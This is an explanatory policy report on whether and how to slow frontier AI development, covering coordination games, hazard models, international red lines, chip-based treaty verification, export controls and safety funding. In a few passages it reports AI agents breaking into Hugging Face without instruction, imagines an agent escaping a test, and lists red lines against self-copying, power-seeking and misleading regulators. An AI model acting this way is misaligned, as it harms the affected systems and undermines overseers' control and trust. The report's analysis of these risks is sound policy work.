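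In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) considered what might follow if automating AI research set off a rapid chain of improvements in which each AI system builds a better one. Olson (2026) reported their warning that the world isn't ready in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Leading academics and senior people at rival companies rarely write such a paper together.

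Self-improvement could also stall, as Conitzer notes, leaving somewhat better versions of familiar AI. Conitzer quotes two writers for Anthropic who argue that even if it didn't stall, most people would feel the effects slowly, because elections and long-term drug studies take as long as ever. These delays are reassuring about the speed of change in hospitals and parliaments, but less so about oversight, because they wouldn't slow down a model inside a company's data centre.

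Existing rules may not help much either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that requirements tied to public release don't cover research that AI carries out inside a company. The paper cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but the researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line around it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. Amodei's speed limit has this problem too, because lawmakers would have to define "much stronger".

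### Can one company slow down alone?

Some supporters of coordination describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off. Conitzer tested this with a simple game. Companies A and B each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1. Each project also causes expected damage *r* to both companies, whoever started it. If *r* is 0.75, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

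| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A loses 0.5 by starting and 0.75 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 0.25 by starting and nothing by holding back. A should therefore start whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. Both start and lose 0.5 each, although both would have been better off if neither had started.

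The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. When *r* is 0.25, both companies gain by starting, even after counting the damage, so neither has a reason to want a slowdown. When *r* is 1.5, a company that starts does itself more harm than good whatever its rival does, so it should hold back on its own and coordination is unnecessary.

This game assumes that two projects are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger. With *r* at 1.5, the payoffs become:

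| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now A should do whatever B does. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but neither wants to be the only one who does. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant's candle will burn the house down anyway, the other may as well enjoy a candle too. Conitzer suggests that people might behave this strangely out of habit, having always lit small candles before the big ones came along.

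Applying the same rules to other values of *r* gives a fuller picture:

| Damage from one project (*r*) | If a second project doubles the damage | If a second project adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting |
| Above 1 | Each should hold back alone | Stag Hunt |

Conitzer acknowledges that the truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, there is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between about 0.67 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each company should hold back even if the other does not. The claim that nobody can slow down alone is therefore true for moderate levels of risk but false for very high ones.

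In practice, the two companies may disagree about *r*. A company that believes *r* is 0.25 will start whatever the other does, so its rival can't prevent that by holding back. A company may also use a lower *r* than the public should, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Both problems make the race harder to stop than it appears in the tables.

Companies have slowed down on their own, at least a little. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has accepted a delay of at least six weeks. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning of trading is weak evidence, though, and a pause of several months would be a much harder test. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to require,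 which suggests that it can tolerate a short delay alone but wants its rivals bound before it accepts a long one.

### What kind of coordination would help?

The kind of agreement that works depends on which game the companies are playing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a company always gains 1 − *r* = 0.25 by starting, so a promise to hold back does little without a larger penalty for breaking it. Companies can't easily fine each other, so this version of the race needs a law to impose that penalty.

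In a Stag Hunt, trust may be enough. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold back. If A starts, its payoff is 1 − *r* either way. If A holds back, it loses *r* only if B starts, so its average payoff is −(1 − *p*)*r*. Holding back is better when:

p > 1/r

A needs to be more than 67% confident in B when *r* is 1.5, but only more than 33% confident when *r* is 3. Embedded evaluators could raise this confidence, since their reports would show each company what its rivals were doing. Even a non-binding letter could help if it showed each company that its rivals were worried too.

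*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers act without their employers, by pledging to step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at all the leading companies do the same. This condition suits a Stag Hunt, a situation in which people do best by cooperating but only if enough others cooperate too, because nobody would have to stop alone. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. However, such a strike would have less effect as AI took over more of the researchers' work.

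Companies also face a legal obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In the game, Conitzer treats the decision as pressing a button, but companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no single moment to hold back unless a law creates one.

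### What would the extra time achieve?

Slowing down doesn't automatically make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains why, using a model of the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. State hazard is the danger from having models of a given capability in the world, and it builds up as time passes. Step hazard is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the frontier moves, however long the move takes. If all these hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is:

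P = 1 − e^(−H)

The paper takes an example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Suppose that 0.2 of this is state hazard and the rest is step hazard. Taking twice as long to reach the same capability would double the state hazard to 0.4 and leave the step hazard unchanged, so the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 80%. But if researchers used the extra time to halve both kinds of hazard, it would fall to about 55%. They would have to reduce the total hazard by about 13% to make up for the longer exposure.

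The value of pacing therefore depends on how productive safety research is. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This is plausible, since AI agents now misbehave in ways that researchers can study, which was much less true in 2023. But nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and the 75% in the example is an assumption too.

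It is also unclear when a slowdown should end. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members listed a great many, from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because the members were imagining different futures. If a small group of interested specialists can't agree on the conditions, the "broad scientific consensus" in the Superintelligence Statement may be a long way off.

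### Objections and replies

The most common objection in Washington is that China would keep developing AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States couldn't stop "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. The Chinese side has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to keep limiting chip exports to China while asking it to cooperate.

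A country in the lead can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. If it is eight months ahead, it can use three of them for safety work and still be five months ahead, though it can use those three months only once. To slow down further, it needs its rival to slow down too, which is why the AI Futures Project wants a deal between the two governments. The objection to slowing down is strong if the risk of losing control of AI is modest, because falling behind is then the main danger. If that risk is high, winning the race would not protect the winner, and both governments would have a selfish reason to hold back.

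Even willing governments would have to check each other's compliance, which one expert thinks could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training at a conference in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that governments can stop AI by targeting the chips. Targeting chips would be far less intrusive than watching every programmer, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. It would work less well if better methods let companies train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

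Delaying AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

These deaths have to be weighed against the chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. If it would kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold is 0.75 points. Both thresholds are small compared with the risks that many specialists report, so someone who accepts those estimates and thinks the time would be used well has a strong case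 for a year's delay. But anyone who doubts that a delay would reduce the risk at all should oppose even a short one. Pacing could also cause fewer deaths than this, because doctors could keep using existing models to look for treatments.

A pause in training could also lead to a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the computing power available to AI companies doubles every year, and a two-year pause stops them from training larger models but not from buying chips. When the pause ended, they could use four times as much computing power at once, together with two years of better methods. The frontier would then advance as far as it would have without the pause, but researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from. This is a serious objection to a simple pause on training, but a weaker one to limits on the supply of chips or to pacing, which would let companies advance in smaller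 steps. A regulator could also make the jump less sudden by lifting a pause gradually.

Finally, critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly responded favourably, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. New York legislator Alex Bores noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits, according to Axios. A company that wanted binding rules would presumably not fight audits, which are among the mildest.

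Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and academics with nothing to sell have made it too. Whether pacing helps the leader depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If the rule caps every company's rate of improvement, the leader stays ahead. If a company has to wait only when its new model is much stronger than anything already available, the leader waits most often and its rivals can catch up. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but doesn't think the AI industry should be left to regulate itself.

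## Should countries agree on prohibitions and treaties?

A country that slows AI development alone may let a rival take the lead, so most plans for a long slowdown depend on an agreement between governments. Two countries could also make a much narrower agreement, such as promising to warn each other about accidents or banning one dangerous use of AI without restricting AI development.

### What countries could agree on

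The main proposals differ in what they would forbid and in how anyone would notice a breach:

| Instrument | What it would ban or share | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on uses | Bans acts such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Leaks, whistleblowers, investigations afterwards |
| Red lines on capabilities | Bans models that can, for example, copy themselves without permission | Tests by developers and outside evaluators |
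| Arms control for AI-enabled weapons | Bans or limits weapons such as drones that kill without human authorisation | Inspections, evidence from battlefields |
| Confidence-building measures | Shares incident alerts and testing methods | One side discovers an incident that the other hid |
| Treaty limiting training | Bans training runs above a set amount of computing | Chip counts, data-centre inspections, satellites |
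| Export controls on chips | Bans sales of advanced chips to certain countries | Customs checks, smuggling investigations |

A red line can prohibit a use of AI, which binds whoever operates it, or a capability, which binds the developer. A model that can help someone make nerve gas crosses a capability red line even if nobody has asked it for that help. Capability red lines therefore depend on tests, which can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

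Arms control for autonomous weapons is similarly hard to verify. Inspectors could count missiles during the Cold War, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

Confidence-building measures help governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, without prohibiting anything. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could use a direct line to explain what happened before Chinese officials decided how to retaliate.

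The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel will only work if someone notices the incidents, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident.

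On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is still unclear what these will forbid. The clearest prohibition the United States and China share dates from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance.

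### What scientists and public figures have asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Beijing in March 2024 they worked with governance scholars, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, on a statement recommending red lines, as described in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should:

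- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

These lines are more specific than most, but they still need a lot of interpretation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Whether this crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on what counts as "serious", and no government had appointed anyone to decide that.

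The scientists turned to enforcement at their next meeting, in Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends emergency preparations, independent audits and research into ways of verifying safety claims. It also proposes a framework under which developers would have to show the authorities that their systems won't cross red lines. A further meeting in July 2025 produced the "Shanghai Consensus", which again called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. The dialogues show that senior scientists on both sides can agree on a text, but their governments would still have to accept it.

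The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader and vaguer. French and international nonprofits launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 10 Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). More than 300 people have now signed, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. More than 90 organisations also support it, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

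The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign suggests an international treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced AI, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its examples of red lines range from AI that launches nuclear weapons to AI that pretends to be human, but it doesn't endorse any particular one, so we can't tell from a signature which prohibitions someone supports.

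With less than a month left, governments are still far from the binding agreement the campaign wanted. This may be partly because many of them have other priorities. In consultations before one AI summit in summer 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. A country with few data centres may worry more about being left out of AI than about what the leading companies build.

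### Where security practitioners would draw the lines

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their 111 American security practitioners which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
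| AI may not conduct cyber operations by itself | 67% |
| AI may not escalate military operations by itself | 65% |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support seems to be highest where the forbidden act is easiest to define. Launching a nuclear weapon is a single, rare act, and each nuclear power knows who may order it. Human authorisation of lethal force is harder to define. Suppose an officer tells a drone to destroy any enemy tank in a certain valley, and an hour later the drone picks one and fires. The officer authorised the mission but never saw the target, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a human authorised the strike.

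"Mass surveillance" is even vaguer. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that opposes using AI for it. This may not show stronger support than the 52%, because the recommendation isn't binding and any government can decide that its own cameras don't count as mass surveillance.

Difficulty of definition can't be the whole explanation, though. "Autonomous cyber operations" is at least as vague as lethal autonomy, yet the share of practitioners who would draw a line there is 11 percentage points higher. What a country would give up probably matters too. The United States already keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches, so it would give up nothing by promising to continue. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are useful when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. The question's wording may also have lowered the figure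 for surveillance. It concerned escalation and large-scale harm, so people who oppose surveillance on privacy grounds may have left it out.

American lawmakers have also accepted the narrowest prohibition most readily. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to bar it from nuclear targeting as well.

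The most popular red line may leave much of the danger unaddressed. Among the 42 practitioners who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, 62% put faulty AI recommendations among the top three risks, and 62% chose automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of an attack could start a nuclear war without crossing the red line, because a human would have made the decision.

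Of all the practitioners, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, 10% were opposed and 17% were unsure. Most of the others gave conditional support. For example, some doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first. However, the same practitioners rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

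The nuclear group preferred modest steps, with 72% supporting confidence-building measures, compared with 62% for prohibitions on specific uses and 59% for using AI to help verify treaties. Only 26% wanted to rely on informal norms alone. Support for prohibitions was much lower than the 96% who want humans to decide on nuclear use. The groups and questions differ, but some people probably favour human control in principle without wanting to negotiate it with Russia or China.

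### How would inspectors check a limit on training?

A treaty limiting training is easier to check than most red lines because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Together, the proposals suggest a process like this:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and moves them into data centres that inspectors can visit.
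2. Inspectors count the chips and check their serial numbers. They also compare the site's electricity use with what those chips should need, since a large excess could mean that there are undeclared chips.
3. Cameras and network sensors monitor the site continuously. Inspectors may also slow the connections between chips, because large-scale training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does.
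4. Developers report each training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If they get a different result, the report may be false.
5. Officials track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.
6. Intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres using satellites, electricity records and informants.

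Much of the verification needs no new technology, since inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and measure electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying another IAEA practice, comparing a building with its plans to check for secret rooms.

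Cryptographic proofs of what a company trained and chips that monitor their own use are less mature. Inspectors also need ways to check a model without learning how to copy it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how to do this without exposing trade secrets. If these methods aren't ready, the draft treaty's crude alternative is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify.

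Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Finding chips that are already hidden is the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but it located the data centres of only 15%. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

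Satellites reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, mainly by their large cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 such chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A government that worked hard at concealment could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

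How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Suppose each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A hidden group of *N* chips would then need this many days to complete a training run of *C* operations:

days = C / (N × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Hidden chips | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 10^25 | Run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
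| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Countries couldn't fully verify that limit, because a government could break it within a year using chips that fit in a single shipping container. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which countries could probably verify, because breaking it within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. But the higher limit would allow some models that the treaty's supporters consider too dangerous.

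The choice will get harder as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, in four years a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only about five weeks to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^27 operations today. Tracking new chips early would limit how many anyone could hide later. Whistleblowers could also expose a project spread over many small sites that satellites would miss.

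### What past arms control suggests

The Global Call's organisers cite several treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate. The strongest example is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors and has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure excludes any weapons that countries did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but international investigators found that its forces later used chemical weapons.

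The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is also on the campaign's list, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining. An AI red line without verification could similarly restrain only the countries that intended to respect it.

Inspections can also fail if inspectors see only what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to grant them. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

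Nuclear inspectors know how much missing material should alarm them, because the amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb stays roughly the same from year to year. AI inspectors would have no such stable threshold, because the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Countries that detect a breach must still decide how to respond. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty had still removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about three decades. An AI treaty that lasted even five years could be worthwhile if researchers used the time well.

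Countries also tend to keep prohibitions only while they can do without the weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. AI has far more uses than mines do, so a broad ban on it would be much harder to maintain. A narrow ban, such as one on AI control of nuclear launches, would be easier to maintain because no government seems to want AI to have that control.

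China's willingness to join a treaty is uncertain. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the race for superintelligence, so it had reason to look for encouraging quotations. China also gave up nothing by making this call. If China or the United States offered to let foreign inspectors into a few of its data centres, that would be much better evidence of its willingness to join.

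### Should the United States keep advanced chips from China?

Export controls don't need China's consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times, including a tightening just before the November 2026 summit. Specialists have debated the controls mostly in essays and testimony, so it is hard to say what share support or oppose them.

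Supporters, including Amodei, argue that chips are China's main bottleneck. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave this claim some support in 2024 when he said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A larger American lead would also give American companies more time to spend on safety without falling behind.

Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called them a failure in 2025 for this reason. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but analysts with no commercial interest make the same argument. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3. So the controls haven't stopped China from catching up, but the gap might have narrowed even sooner without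 them.

Smuggling weakens the controls too. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about seven months.

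The two sides also disagree about timing. If AI becomes dangerously powerful within three years, a temporary American lead may be very valuable, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten years may come too late to matter. If powerful AI takes 15 years, the controls may have helped create a competitor for little gain.

The export controls could help or hurt a future treaty. They could hurt it by pushing China to build a separate supply chain, which would make new chips harder to track. Inspectors can track them only because so few companies make them. Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that restricting the machines that make chips slows that effort. The controls also let Washington offer to sell China advanced chips on condition that they go into data centres open to inspection. China would get more computing power, and inspectors would have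 fewer chips to search for.

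## How much should be spent on safety research, and on what?

Several of the measures above rely on methods that don't work well yet, such as tests that a model can't recognise as tests, or inspections that don't expose trade secrets. Safety research might improve them, and a foundation or government can fund it without a treaty or a rival's consent. That makes research funding easy to support, but it leaves open how much to spend and on which projects.

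### What AI researchers say about the amount

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. They defined safety research as AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, rather than improving their capabilities. The definition excluded any reduction in risk that comes from better capabilities.

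| Year | Respondents | Share who wanted a higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be due to chance, but the two-point rise after that could easily be. The 2023 majority is fairly robust to non-response bias, since it would disappear only if people who didn't reply were far less favourable than those who did.

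The answers don't show how much more safety research people wanted. Somebody who wanted 10% more and somebody who wanted ten times as much could both have chosen "more". Spending has also risen a lot since 2023. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives one estimate of total AI safety spending in 2017, about $9 million. Foundations alone expect to give about 200 times that in 2026. A researcher who asked for more in 2023 might be content with the current level.

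### The call for a third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. The money would go to problems such as overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending society against misuse. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were on safety.

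The article is a consensus statement, not a survey, and its 25 co-authors, who include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, did not calculate the fraction. They justified it by the stakes and described it as comparable to funding for capabilities, though a third for safety could leave twice as much for capabilities. If a funder spends *s* on safety and *c* on capabilities, the target is:

s / (s + c) ≥ 1/3, which means s ≥ c/2

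For a company, much of the cost is computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions, but they make it possible to see what a third would involve:

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety as a share of research |
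|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| A third, if capability research pays | 37% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| A third, if customers pay | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

If the extra computing for safety comes from capability research, the company also slows down. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of its computing, so cutting capability research's share from 50% to 37% would slow progress by about 14%. The call for a third to go to safety could therefore work as a mild form of pacing. If the computing comes from customers instead, new models arrive on time, but customers lose almost half their computing.

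Taking computing from capability research does less harm when that research already uses a large share, because trimming it then delays better models only slightly. In Gan's model, capability research is always the less harmful source once its share passes about 64%. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading company devoted at least 73% of its computing spending to uses other than serving paying customers.

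Gan also estimates that extra safety research could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the initial danger. Customers would give up about two months' worth of services. Safety research would get most of its extra share early, because knowledge gained then can protect against more of the later danger. These estimates rest on an assumed relationship between computing and safety, which nobody has measured, so they can't justify a particular budget.

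A pledge can also shrink as a share of a company's computing power as the company grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its initial stock is about 1% of its total after four years. A rule that tracks the current budget, like the one in *Science*, would avoid this problem. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work less than a year after making the pledge.

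### What funders spend now

Foundations are the easiest funders to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 11 of them. Together they gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The five largest are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
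| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Many of these numbers are estimates. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is twice what it reported for the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice, because foundations give to each other.

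None of the leading companies seems to publish what it spends on safety research, so outsiders can't check how close they are to a third. More is known about their other spending. One of Anthropic's computing contracts, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $15 billion a year, about eight times what all the foundations expect to give. If 73% of this capacity went to research, a third of that research share would be worth about $3.7 billion a year. The contract is not among the company's largest, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

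Government spending is harder to assess. In July, the United States pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). A third of that would be about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the foundations expect to give this year. But much of the money may pay for using AI in other sciences, and Bengio and his co-authors might not count that as part of an AI research budget.

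### How the definition changes the total

The total depends on whether "safety research" means research in the strict sense of the AI Impacts survey or anything that protects people from AI. Four recent commitments show the difference:

| Commitment | Amount | Is it research aimed mainly at reducing AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants in 2026 | $1.8 billion | Partly, since some pays for policy work and training |
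| NVIDIA's computing for UK safety researchers | $50 million a year for five years | Yes, though it is computing capacity rather than money |
| Four UK security programmes | £415 million | Some may be, but the total includes cyber defence |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence fund | $1 billion | Mostly not |

NVIDIA has committed $250 million in compute to U.K. AI safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The UK's £415 million for security programmes includes £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI's US$1 billion commitment to cyberdefence will give operators of essential American services AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits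 Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

At $1.30 to the pound, the four add up to about $3.4 billion. This total is only a rough upper figure because it mixes yearly sums with pledges that may run for longer. The strict definition excludes OpenAI's fund and most of the UK money. If half of the foundation money also goes to things other than research, about $950 million remains, less than a third of the broad total.

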